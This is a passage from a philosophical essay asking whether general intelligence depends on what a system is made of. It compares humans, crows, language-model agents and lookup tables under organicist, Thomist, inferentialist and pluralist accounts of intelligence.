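2. To have a goal of its own, an agent must want something, and to want something it must have needs.
3. Organisms have needs because they have to keep making and maintaining themselves.
4. An algorithm doesn't make or maintain itself. It turns inputs into outputs in a space that others have defined, and others decide what counts as success.
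5. So no algorithm is generally intelligent, however wide its abilities.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends the same contrast between living systems, which set their own goals because they make themselves, and algorithms, which do not. He has maintained this view as AI has improved. In a July 2026 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he stressed that living systems, unlike algorithms, can judge which problems are relevant.

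Roli and colleagues' second argument is about affordances. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to a particular agent with particular goals. A twig affords fishing for grubs to a hungry crow with a suitable beak, but not to a cow. They argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object might have, that algorithms therefore can't deal with them, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. They illustrate this flexibility with a number puzzle. The solution is to count the closed loops in the shapes of the digits, so that an 8 counts as two, a 6 as one and a 1 as zero. Looking for an algebraic rule leads to no simple answer.

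It's hard to see why the missing list should matter so much, since the crow doesn't have a list of every use for a twig either. It only has to find one that works, and an algorithm can also search for a use, or learn to recognize one, without a complete list. Suppose, too, that a computer could simulate the chemistry of a crow's brain well enough to predict what the crow would do next, and used the predictions to steer a mechanical crow. The mechanical crow would discover new uses for twigs whenever the real one would have, and it would be running an algorithm. To avoid this result, Roli and colleagues have to maintain that no algorithm could predict a crow that well, even in principle. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, raises a similar doubt about Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that nobody can perfectly model the system that underlies human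 thought. He replies that they have shown this to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematical techniques, and not in logic.

Roli and colleagues also wrote that AI systems largely fail to deal with ambiguity, but they were describing the systems of early 2022, so their claim is not evidence about current agents.

These objections don't defeat the argument from needs, because even a perfect mechanical crow wouldn't need grubs. One commenter in a forum discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that a language model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, already give it an internal history from which its actions arise. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines merely react to the latest input, but having a history doesn't mean the model needs anything. A model that gives bad answers may lose its users, but it doesn't have to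 do anything to keep its weights from disappearing.

Functionalists do better to question the first premise. A codebreaker may spend her career on messages that her superiors choose, judged by standards that they set. She also has needs and wants, but these don't seem to be what makes her good at breaking codes, and a colleague with no other interests might be just as intelligent. Jaeger could answer that she still has to judge which of a thousand details in a message are relevant, and that this takes more than following orders. That's true, but an agent with a long task also has to pick out the relevant details, and how well it does so is a question about its performance. The disagreement is also partly about the word "intelligence". Roli and colleagues accept that people may build powerful algorithmic systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". A follower of Legg and Hutter would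 say that such systems have general intelligence and lack only a life of their own.

On this view, an intelligent alien that maintained itself would qualify whatever it was made of, since organizational closure is a pattern of activity and doesn't require carbon. For the same reason, it is doubtful whether the view is fully essentialist. It comes close to Cao's position that biology matters because of the functions it makes possible, and a functionalist could add self-maintenance to the role that defines intelligence. Roli and colleagues confine their conclusion to the current algorithmic approach to AI, which includes robots controlled by algorithms as well as disembodied programs. The conclusion might not apply to a manufactured thing that really built and repaired itself by other means.

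The argument is about intelligence, not consciousness. Roli and colleagues say that "choice", as they use the word, does not imply consciousness, awareness or mental states, and that even bacteria choose in this sense.

### The nature of the person

Catholic writers have developed a much older view, which goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Its main official statement about machines is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two departments of the Holy See published in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing for humans and for AI. According to the note, human intelligence is a faculty of the person as a whole, while intelligence in AI is a functional notion, because people judge the system by whether its responses are appropriate, regardless of how it generates them.

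The human faculty has two sides in this tradition. *Intellectus* is the immediate grasp of a truth, as when somebody simply sees that a whole is bigger than its part. *Ratio* is reasoning, in which a person works towards a judgment step by step. The Vatican adds that a person's rationality also shapes willing, loving, choosing and desiring, as well as the bodily functions connected with them. People acquire their intelligence by growing up with bodies, feelings and relationships, and they may learn from an illness or a sunset. The argument of the note is approximately this:

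1. Human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, a unity of body and soul, and the person exercises it through a body, in a personal history and in relationships, with an openness to truth and goodness.
2. An AI system has no body of this kind, no such history or relationships, and no such openness.
3. So an AI system doesn't have the faculty, although it can imitate some of its results.
4. To call an AI system intelligent is only to say that it performs certain tasks.

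Functionalists can accept nearly all of this, since they never said that a language-model agent has *human* intelligence. To rule out a common definition, the Vatican would have to show that intelligence as such requires features like a body and a personal history. But the note also describes human intelligence as a reflection of the "Divine Intelligence" that created the world, and in Catholic teaching God's divine nature has no body and doesn't grow up. So something can be intelligent, in some sense, without several of the features that distinguish human intelligence. Aquinas would answer that words like "intelligent" apply to God and to creatures only by analogy. That's a respectable answer, but anyone who gives it must also explain why the word can't apply to machines by analogy too.

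The note also raises a moral worry that is best kept separate. The Vatican fears that equating human intelligence with AI will encourage people to value one another for the work they can do, an attitude it calls "functionalist". It insists that an unborn child or an unconscious person has full dignity. However, a functionalist about intelligence can consistently believe that a person's worth doesn't depend on having any intelligence.

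The Vatican followed *Antiqua et Nova* with the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which the pope signed on 15 May and which concerns the protection of the human person in the time of AI. According to a commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the encyclical is new mainly in its scope and authority, since an encyclical ranks above a note from Vatican departments. *Antiqua et Nova* is probably still the better guide to what the Vatican means by intelligence.

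The American philosopher Edward Feser works in the same tradition but gives a definition that is easier to test. His *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) responds to a *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which answers yes and defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser objects that this definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", and too broad because a good imitation would satisfy it. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, because pyrite is yellow too.

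Feser's remaining complaint is that Chen and colleagues mistake what follows from intelligence for intelligence itself. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature, but these features follow from what water is, and heavy water shares them. In his view, skill in mathematics, language and science likewise follows from intelligence. The essence of intelligence consists of three connected capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. His case against AI then runs:

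1. To be intelligent is to have these three capacities.
2. Having a concept requires a grasp of meaning.
3. A computer responds only to the physical properties of the representations it processes, and never to their meaning.
4. So a computer has no concepts and isn't intelligent, however good its output.

Feser applies this to machine learning as much as to older programs. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a system that responds only to the letters can still produce sensible sentences about love. More data makes the imitation more convincing but doesn't turn it into understanding. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however astonishing it is, because we know the performer uses sleight of hand.

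Comparing the imitation of reasoning to sleight of hand begs the question. Sleight of hand can't be real magic because "magic" means something that ordinary methods can't achieve, but Feser's definition of intelligence doesn't mention methods. An engineer trying to imitate a kidney may build a machine that really does filter blood. The two sides disagree about whether imitating reasoning is more like imitating magic or imitating a kidney.

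A functionalist could accept the first premise almost word for word, since it describes what an intelligent thing can do without specifying what kind of thing it must be. Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills for reaching goals under previously unknown conditions, and includes abstraction and deduction among its methods. His list overlaps considerably with Feser's. The two views differ over the third premise's claim about computers. The obvious reply to that claim is that neurons also respond only to physical properties, since a neuron fires because of the chemicals and voltages that reach it, whatever they mean. If this disqualifies a computer, it seems to disqualify a brain as well.

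Searle would say that brains have special causal powers, while writers in Feser's tradition usually say that human understanding isn't purely physical. Catholic Answers' *Can AI Become Just Like Man*, borrowing from Feser, argues that anything purely physical is open to many interpretations and has no exact meaning of its own. Suppose a calculator has only ever received numbers below a million. Its behaviour so far fits addition equally as well as a rule that agrees with addition below a million and gives 5 for everything above. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar example famous. The calculator's wiring doesn't determine which rule it follows either, because the wiring might be faulty, and only the designer's intentions determine what counts as a fault. But when a person adds, the argument goes, she definitely means addition, so her understanding must be more than a physical process.

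If that argument works, no purely physical machine will ever understand anything, but it faces serious objections. Many philosophers deny that human thought is as determinate as the argument requires, and others think that a physical thing's history and surroundings can fix what its states mean. The argument also depends on a claim about the human mind that most functionalists reject, so it can't persuade them just by pointing out a defect in computers they had overlooked.

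Feser's argument is about intelligence alone, since his definition doesn't include feeling. The Vatican mixes the two, because it counts emotions and lived experience as part of human intelligence. Neither view has to exclude aliens. Feser grants that genuine intelligence can look different from how it looks in humans, and an alien that used abstract concepts and logical arguments would meet his definition. An alien with a body, a history and companions could have much of what the Vatican describes. The complaint about anthropocentrism is stronger when it concerns animals on Earth, as the crow shows.

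### The four hosts

| Host | Causal powers | Living organization | Nature of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Understands | Generally intelligent | Intelligent |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably understands some things | Has some general intelligence | Not intelligent in the full sense |
| Language-model agent | Doesn't understand because of its program | Able, but not generally intelligent | Imitates intelligence |
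| Lookup table | Doesn't understand | Not intelligent | Imitates intelligence |

Searle's reasons for crediting dogs and apes with mental states apply fairly well to a bird, which behaves intelligibly and has a nervous system made of neurons. Roli and colleagues go further and say that birds, like humans and other mammals, sometimes show general intelligence in their behaviour. But the Vatican says that the capacity for abstraction sets humans apart from animals, and Feser's definition requires propositions and logical inference, which a creature without language may well lack. On this view, the crow's hook shows a lower kind of cleverness. Coelho Mollo requires definitions of intelligence to be species-neutral, which would rule out such a boundary unless somebody justified it independently.

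The agent fails on all three views, but they differ on what change, if any, would help. Its network learned from data instead of following hand-written rules, but this makes no difference to Searle, because running the network is still arithmetic that the man in the room could do on paper, given enough time. Searle's argument leaves open whether the computer's chips have the right causal powers, though he would see no reason to think they do. Roli and colleagues would want a machine that maintained itself and wasn't under an algorithm's control, while for Feser no improvement to the machine would help.

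The lookup table is an easy case for essentialists. Pelczar's version, which uses a radio-controlled human body, is a little harder for Roli and colleagues because the body is alive and its cells maintain themselves. Roli and colleagues can reply that an agent's choices must come at least partly from its own organization, and all of this body's choices come from a spreadsheet.

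## The view that general intelligence is the capacity to give and ask for reasons

One can accept most of Feser's definition of intelligence, with its concepts, propositions and logical inferences, and still reject his reason for excluding machines. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom also think that a creature needs concepts to understand anything. But they think it grasps a concept by learning to take part in a social practice, in which people make claims, ask one another for reasons and hold one another to what they have said. That makes them unusual functionalists, because the role they care about is a position among other speakers and has little to do with solving problems.

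Sellars and Brandom think a sentence is a claim only where other people can hold somebody to it. Wedding vows work in much the same way. A couple who say "I do" at a rehearsal make the same sounds they will make at the wedding the next day, but the words marry them only at the wedding. The difference lies in what everybody present takes the words to do, which a recording of the couple wouldn't reveal.

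### Claims and commitments

Sellars wrote about "the logical space of reasons" in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He argued that when we say a person knows something, we are crediting her with a position she could justify if asked, rather than describing a state inside her. A thermometer may register the temperature of a room more reliably than anybody in it, but it can't justify its reading, so it doesn't know that the room is warm.

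Brandom makes a similar point with a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red, until it is as accurate as a person. A person who calls a scarf red will also agree that it is coloured, deny that it is green, and reconsider if she learns that she saw it under a red bulb. The parrot does none of this. If the trainer also teaches it to say "coloured", it will make both sounds, but neither will be a reason for the other.

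A large part of understanding a word is knowing what follows from applying it. In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) describes the content of a sentence as its role as a premise and a conclusion. He also thinks that a speaker takes on a certain standing by making a claim, which he describes in terms of commitment and entitlement.

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the scarf in the drawer is red. This commits her to its being coloured and not green, whether or not she has thought about either. She has also given Ben permission to rely on her word, and he may ask how she knows. She says that she saw the scarf this morning, which entitles her to the claim until Ben points out that the only bulb in the room is red. Ana is still committed to the claim because she hasn't withdrawn it, but she is no longer entitled to it. She must either find a better reason or take the claim back.

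In such exchanges, each speaker keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including her own, and updates them after every remark. Brandom calls this "scorekeeping". Ana's score and Ben's can differ. If Ben knows that the scarf was a present from Carla, he can count Ana as committed to the claim that Carla's present is red, even if she doesn't know that Carla gave it.

Most of these inferences don't depend on formal logic. Anyone who understands the words can infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple", and Sellars thought this step was good without the added premise that all apples are fruit. Philosophers call such steps material inferences. On Brandom's account, logical words such as "if" let people state the inferences they already make, so that others can dispute them. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) arranges Brandom's creatures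 on three levels. Simple performers, such as the parrot with its one word, respond reliably to their surroundings. Rational beings make claims and use them as reasons, and logical beings can also put their rules of inference into words and argue about them.

### Too thick and too thin

Brandom writes about sapience, not general intelligence. The philosopher Reza Negarestani connects the two, and he begins *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI* by criticizing both sides of the usual debate.

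Negarestani thinks the sceptics picture the human as a creature with a particular biology or kind of experience, and build so much of this into general intelligence that no artefact could ever have it. Organicism is an obvious example of this thick notion. Many people who hope to build intelligent machines make the opposite mistake. They start with abilities that are widespread in nature, such as simple problem-solving, and assume that general intelligence is just much more of the same, which leaves a notion too thin to classify anything. Negarestani thinks both camps take the same narrow picture of the human for granted and differ only in whether they inflate or deflate it.

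Negarestani calls the builders' method "hard parochialism". The builders abstract some basic abilities from simple cases, realize them in a machine, and look for a way to join them together. The label is surprising, since people who think this way often pride themselves on not being anthropocentric. Fields and Levin, for instance, look well beyond humans and count insulin pumps as simple robots. Negarestani argues that researchers don't stop thinking like humans by declaring the human case irrelevant. They still bring their own senses, language and theoretical habits to their description of intelligence in general, and they are less likely to notice this because they no longer check for it.

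He instead begins with the human abilities that matter. These include transforming oneself in a sustained and organized way, weighing values, acting purposefully on objective knowledge, and dealing with others by negotiation, persuasion or even threats and plots. An artificial general intelligence would need these abilities too, but it could have them without a human brain or body, so it should mirror human functions rather than human structure.

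On this view, the abilities that make up general intelligence depend on reasoning with others. In a conversation about Negarestani's 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani and Mackay discuss two ideas that the book takes from Hegel: that intelligence can be defined only by what it does, and that it always implies a community with a shared language. The book develops these ideas through an imaginary automaton called Kanzi, which acquires self-awareness and language by interacting with adult guardians. The best argument for treating this capacity as *general* intelligence is probably that a creature that can ask for reasons can ask for them about any subject, including its own goals and methods, whereas another new skill would let it do only one more thing.

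Negarestani calls the mirroring of human functions soft parochialism. He thinks it is necessary because nobody can identify the abilities a general intelligence needs without studying human abilities. But it isn't sufficient, because human abilities come mixed with features that humans just happen to have. A designer who copied the ability to deliberate might also copy the pace of human speech, or the small number of things a person can keep in mind at once.

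Negarestani calls the source of such features "transcendental structures", meaning whatever shapes a being's experience in advance. They include its body and nervous system, the grammar of its language, the theories it has learned and the society it lives in. In the conversation with Mackay, he asks why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans. So he wants people to pursue a second project alongside the engineering, finding out which features of their experience are contingent and trying to change them. AI research needn't wait for this project to finish, but he thinks present human nature can't be the final model for a machine, because the most important thing about humans is their ability to revise what they are.

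Negarestani's complaint about thin definitions is only partly convincing. Pebbles and planets both have mass, and mass is still a useful quantity. A thin definition can also classify things if it comes with a threshold, as Coelho Mollo's does. Negarestani therefore has to rely on his claim that mind differs in kind from the simple abilities found throughout nature. He told Mackay in 2018 that piling up learning algorithms could never yield standards for appraising and revising claims. Language models make this harder to believe. They learn mostly by predicting text, yet even philosophers who deny that the models understand anything now accept that they can offer reasons and retract claims. Either piling up learning algorithms worked to some extent, or what the models do isn't really reasoning.

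Negarestani also needs a way to distinguish essential functions from contingent ones, but humans are the only community of reasoners anyone has studied. Kanzi doesn't help much here, because Negarestani invented it and decides what it learns. A largely admiring review, Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), lists among the book's open questions how exactly normative judgements emerge, which anyone who wanted to build Kanzi would need to know.

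### Do language models make claims?

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton considers a language model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". It isn't obvious that anybody has made a claim, even though readers can infer from the answer that Paris is in France and that Lyon isn't the capital. They can also plan a trip around the answer, and the model will adjust what it says if they correct it.

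Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory, inferentialism, fits the way large language models work. Programmers wrote logical rules into older AI systems by hand. A language model learns from ordinary text to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple", and its imperfect grasp of formal logic is a by-product. Sellars and Brandom think humans come to logic in roughly the same order, learning everyday inferences first.

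Arai and Tsugawa find another parallel in how models handle pronouns. They gave BERT, an early language model, the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy" and examined its attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. The weights strongly connected "it" to "that" and "pig". Brandom likewise explains words such as "it" by their links to earlier words. The parallel is real, but it comes from one sentence and a small part of an old model, and a link between two words is much less than a commitment.

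Their argument about training with human feedback is more relevant to commitment. People compare two answers to the same question, *x*, and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*. It does this by minimizing the average of

−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

over many comparisons, where *y*₁ is the answer that people preferred, *y*₂ is the other answer, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, this quantity is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the quantity is about 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards agreement with people's choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, without straying too far from how it behaved before. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction, like the corrections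 that teach people what they ought to say.

The formula is flawed because it includes only people's preferences. If the people doing the comparing prefer a flattering falsehood, producing it doesn't count as an error by this measure. Brandom rejects what he calls regularism, the theory that norms are only regularities in behaviour, because it can't distinguish what people do from what they ought to do.

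Arai and Tsugawa reply with a distinction that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An outsider who watches a community sees only that its members tend to penalize certain remarks, while a member sees that the remarks are *wrong*. This reply works for children, since their lessons would also look like conditioning to a sufficiently distant observer. But it works for a language model only if the model is a member of the community, which is the point in dispute. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts in the way sapience requires.

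Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he thinks they only simulate assertion. When adults correct a child, he argues, they treat her as committed to what she said and answerable for it, whereas training only adjusts a model until its output has the right statistical pattern. In his view, the model's behaviour conforms to rules, but the model doesn't follow them and never commits itself to what it says.

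His appeal to statistics is the weaker part of this argument. It describes how the model works, but Brandom thinks a speaker's commitments depend on how people treat one another, so nobody could discover them by looking at how her brain works. Sambrotta's stronger point is that no agent stands behind a chatbot's words. If an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund and the money never arrives, she will complain to the airline, because the chatbot's words committed the airline, not the chatbot. As Sambrotta points out, in most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot it isn't clear that anybody is in the airline's position.

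*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that an algorithm's output leads people to update their scores, but the algorithm keeps no score of its own. This is less obvious for an agent that keeps a record of its work. If it records a file as missing on Monday, finds the file on Tuesday, and corrects every part of its plan that relied on the mistake, it has done at least some of what a scorekeeper does.

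There is a little evidence on how reliably language models do this. Mohiz Muhammad tested whether a model would take responsibility for changing its mind, partly by giving it a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its views, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for the claims it withdrew. One small test can't show much about language models in general. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, adds that a model may refer to the right thing and still make false or unstable statements about it. If a model affirms something to one user and denies it to another, we have no settled way to decide whether it has contradicted itself.

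Leighton takes a middle position by distinguishing sensitivity to norms from responsibility for them. Language models are sensitive to norms, because they adjust to corrections and repair misunderstandings, but they aren't responsible for them, because they don't treat what they say as a commitment for which others can hold them accountable. Leighton concludes that models participate in language, though not as responsible agents. That seems about right, but it means they lack sapience in Brandom's sense, which also requires responsibility.

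Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Leighton points out that maps have no intentions either, yet people draw conclusions from them and correct errors in them. The comparison shows how a model's output could mean something, but not that the *model* means anything by it, since nobody thinks a map makes claims.

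None of these writers has to show that a model feels anything. Sambrotta counts Simonelli's paper *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which approaches language models through inferentialism, among recent proposals that sapience can exist without sentience. Sambrotta's own criticism is that models lack commitments, which a machine could presumably lack with or without feelings.

### Crows and infants

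A definition of intelligence that requires the ability to make claims excludes crows and six-month-old babies. Many people will think this is a good reason to reject it.

Inferentialists can reply that the crow is a sentient problem-solver but not a sapient one, and that saying so doesn't belittle it. Sambrotta stresses that sentience, as Brandom uses the word, includes the flexible, purposeful way animals deal with their surroundings in light of their needs, which is more than the reliable responses of a thermostat or a land mine. A crow may be better than most people at getting food out of a hole, but as far as anyone knows, crows don't ask each other to justify how they shape their tools.

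Infants are still learning to give and ask for reasons. Parents answer a baby as though she had said something long before she has, and she gradually learns to hold herself and others to what they say. Leighton's example is a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. If she then pushes the cookie away, her parents may ask what she did want, and she begins to learn that words have consequences.

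This reply raises a difficult question about machines, because people also answer chatbots as though they had said something. Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks a child partly grasps the norms of reasoning, while a model responds only to norms about which words occur together. But if a model's replies are sensitive to what follows from what, anyone who rejects the comparison has to explain why the model doesn't partly grasp the norms of reasoning too.

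The reply about the crow also depends partly on what "general intelligence" means. If it means competence across many kinds of task, a crow could have some without ever giving a reason. Coelho Mollo objects to choosing language as the test of intelligence mainly on the grounds that humans happen to have it. Negarestani can answer that his definition requires a practice rather than a particular species, so crows or aliens that gave and asked for reasons would qualify.

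A harder case is a chess champion who loses her language after a stroke but plays as well as before. She can no longer defend a move to anyone, yet it would be odd to say that she has lost her intelligence. An inferentialist might reply that she learned to think by talking to others and still treats a bad move as a mistake. That is plausible, but it means that a player can treat something as a mistake without saying anything, and then it is hard to see why a crow that discards a bent twig couldn't do so to some degree.

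### The four hosts

On this view, an adult human is generally intelligent, thanks to other people. A crow is not, however many problems it can solve. Having feathers and an unusual brain doesn't disqualify it, and crows would count as generally intelligent if they turned out to challenge and defend one another's calls.

Being artificial doesn't disqualify a language-model agent, but whether it qualifies is disputed. Sambrotta thinks it only simulates the practice of giving reasons, while Leighton thinks it takes part without being responsible for what it says. It would have a much better claim to general intelligence if it kept to its commitments from one conversation to the next and people could hold it to them. People and institutions would have to make part of that change, so an agent might come closer to being intelligent without any change to its network, as a couple can become married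 without any change to their brains. Negarestani would also want the agent to help revise the standards by which its community reasons.

The lookup table could produce defences of its replies as good as a person's in any conversation, and people who didn't know what it was would treat it as a speaker. If being treated as a speaker were enough for general intelligence, the table would be generally intelligent. The natural answer is that the claims belong to the person who wrote the entries. She thought of every challenge in advance and chose a reply to it, so the table passes on her commitments as a letter would. A table that acquired the same entries by chance would have no author, so on this view it would make no claims.

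## The view that there is no common denominator

Functionalists, essentialists and inferentialists disagree about what general intelligence is, but they all assume that the phrase names one thing. A word can be useful without doing so. Jewellers sold jade for centuries before chemists found that the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so how hard jade is depends on which mineral is meant. Some philosophers and scientists think that "intelligence" also covers more than one thing, and that questions about how intelligent a crow or a machine is therefore have no single answer. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On that description, the answer to whether AI already has it is both "yes in a sense" and "no in a sense".

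### Abilities that don't line up

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticize the linear model, which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. On this model, a chess program sits low because it can do only one thing, artificial general intelligence sits near the human level, and superintelligence sits far above it. Predictions that machine intelligence will grow exponentially depend on such a line, because a growth curve has to measure a quantity.

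Somebody could construct a single measure of general intelligence by weighting different types of task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the result would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different number. Using humans as the standard doesn't help. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they are bad at spelling, and humans can't sense electrical fields in water or dodge a softball while hovering.

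In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, so the model allows one definition to cover humans, animals and machines. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that the abilities this definition covers add up to a single quantity, and they doubt that one unified capacity underlies them.

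On this view, an intelligence is "familiar" to the extent that it resembles typical human intelligence, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. A strange intelligence may be far better than any human at one task and far worse at another.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers fooled by doctored pictures were responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. This counts against critics' claim that mistakes such as labeling a strawberry as a toy poodle prove that classifiers have no idea what they are looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which also make people get simple things wrong, but which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They also don't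 think a high IQ score is enough to show that a language model has general intelligence. Skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with wider abilities in humans, they argue, but we can't assume that it does in a language model.

They blame the linear model for making one silly mistake look decisive, but I don't think placing intelligence on a line is enough to do that. Chess players can be ranked on a line too, and a grandmaster who carelessly loses her queen is still a grandmaster.

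A mistake is strong evidence against general intelligence only if tasks have the same order of difficulty for everybody. A teacher can infer that a pupil who does long division can also add, because pupils learn addition first. We have no reason to expect a crow or a neural network to follow the same order as humans. Still, failures at twenty unrelated kinds of task would be good evidence that an agent's intelligence wasn't very general, even on the nonlinear model.

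### Intelligence and a way of life

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and deny that an agent has any intelligence by itself. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context", the agent together with parts of its surroundings. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone.

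Barack and Jaegle adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man with Alzheimer's disease. With a notebook of directions, he easily finds his way through Manhattan to a museum. Without it he takes wrong turns, but he eventually gets there because the streets form a regular grid. In a forest, with no notebook or phone, he wanders at random. His brain is the same each time, so Barack and Jaegle attribute the navigation to the man together with whatever he relies on.

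One might object that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, and carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle answer that the context includes only what matters for a particular type of task. The man needs oxygen for everything he does, so oxygen isn't part of the context, but he needs the notebook specifically to navigate. This answer isn't quite enough, because a swimmer needs water specifically to swim, yet the ability to swim belongs to the swimmer. But their argument about comparison still holds, since performance depends on context wherever one draws the boundary of the agent.

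The main example compares Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but Fred outdid his rivals at one of the hardest crafts of his time, while George is merely content. Fred might not have excelled if he had grown up in George's world. He succeeded partly because he came from the right family, obeyed his teachers without question for years and had very steady hands, and some of these traits might be useless or even harmful in George's job.

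The same difficulty affects research on animals. Barack and Jaegle point out that scientists long underestimated other species by testing them in settings unlike those they had adapted to. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* adds that tests often use tasks that suit human strengths, and that researchers compare animals with human infants.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. An IQ test measures how well people do on that test in a classroom-like setting, and a set of tasks for AI systems likewise defines one more particular task. They say the idea of a truly general artificial intelligence is incoherent unless "general" is qualified. They do accept comparisons between two agents on one task, or on an average with stated weights.

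The argument is less damaging to general intelligence than Barack and Jaegle suppose. A woman who finds her way through a city, a forest and an unfamiliar airport relies on her surroundings each time, but she keeps succeeding as they change, and something about *her* may explain why. Barack and Jaegle can reply, correctly, that she would fail in other places and that nobody has a neutral way to decide which places count. But this is the problem of weights again, and it doesn't depend on treating the notebook as part of the man.

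### LeCun and Hassabis

The computer scientist Yann LeCun also thinks that humans are good mainly at what their way of life requires. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, which he said "we suck" at because we can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

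LeCun and three co-authors develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They think people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

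Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he claimed that brains are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

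Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must give an answer for each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of facts. There are therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, a number with more than three hundred digits, and nobody could learn more than a negligible fraction of them.

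However, almost none of these rules has a pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorize its answers. If general intelligence required mastering them all, no finite system could have it, which is roughly what Hassabis meant when he distinguished general from universal intelligence. But his own standard, generality in the Turing-machine sense, is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory could run any learning program, so by that standard it would be as general as a person.

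Hassabis's stronger argument is that humans invented chess. Carlsen's losses to computers show that humans play chess at a low level by a machine's standards, but general intelligence is supposed to be about range, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for chess in particular. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can quickly learn a wide range of things, but they would rather call this adaptability and measure it by how fast a system acquires useful new skills. They don't define "useful", so somebody still has to decide which skills count.

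The two men disagreed about the concept of general intelligence, but at Davos in January 2026 both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has since sounded more optimistic, and according to The Decoder he now thinks artificial general intelligence is possible within five years.

### Intelligence in the observer

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, locate intelligence in the people who attribute it. They call it a "hominin-shaped heuristic", a quick way for humans to notice valued traits in one another. Our ancestors could, for example, copy a neighbour's way of surviving leopards if they noticed that the neighbour had found one. Desmond and Haslam think people therefore evolved to pay attention when somebody achieves more than expected, and that "intelligence" is the word people use for what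 causes the surprise.

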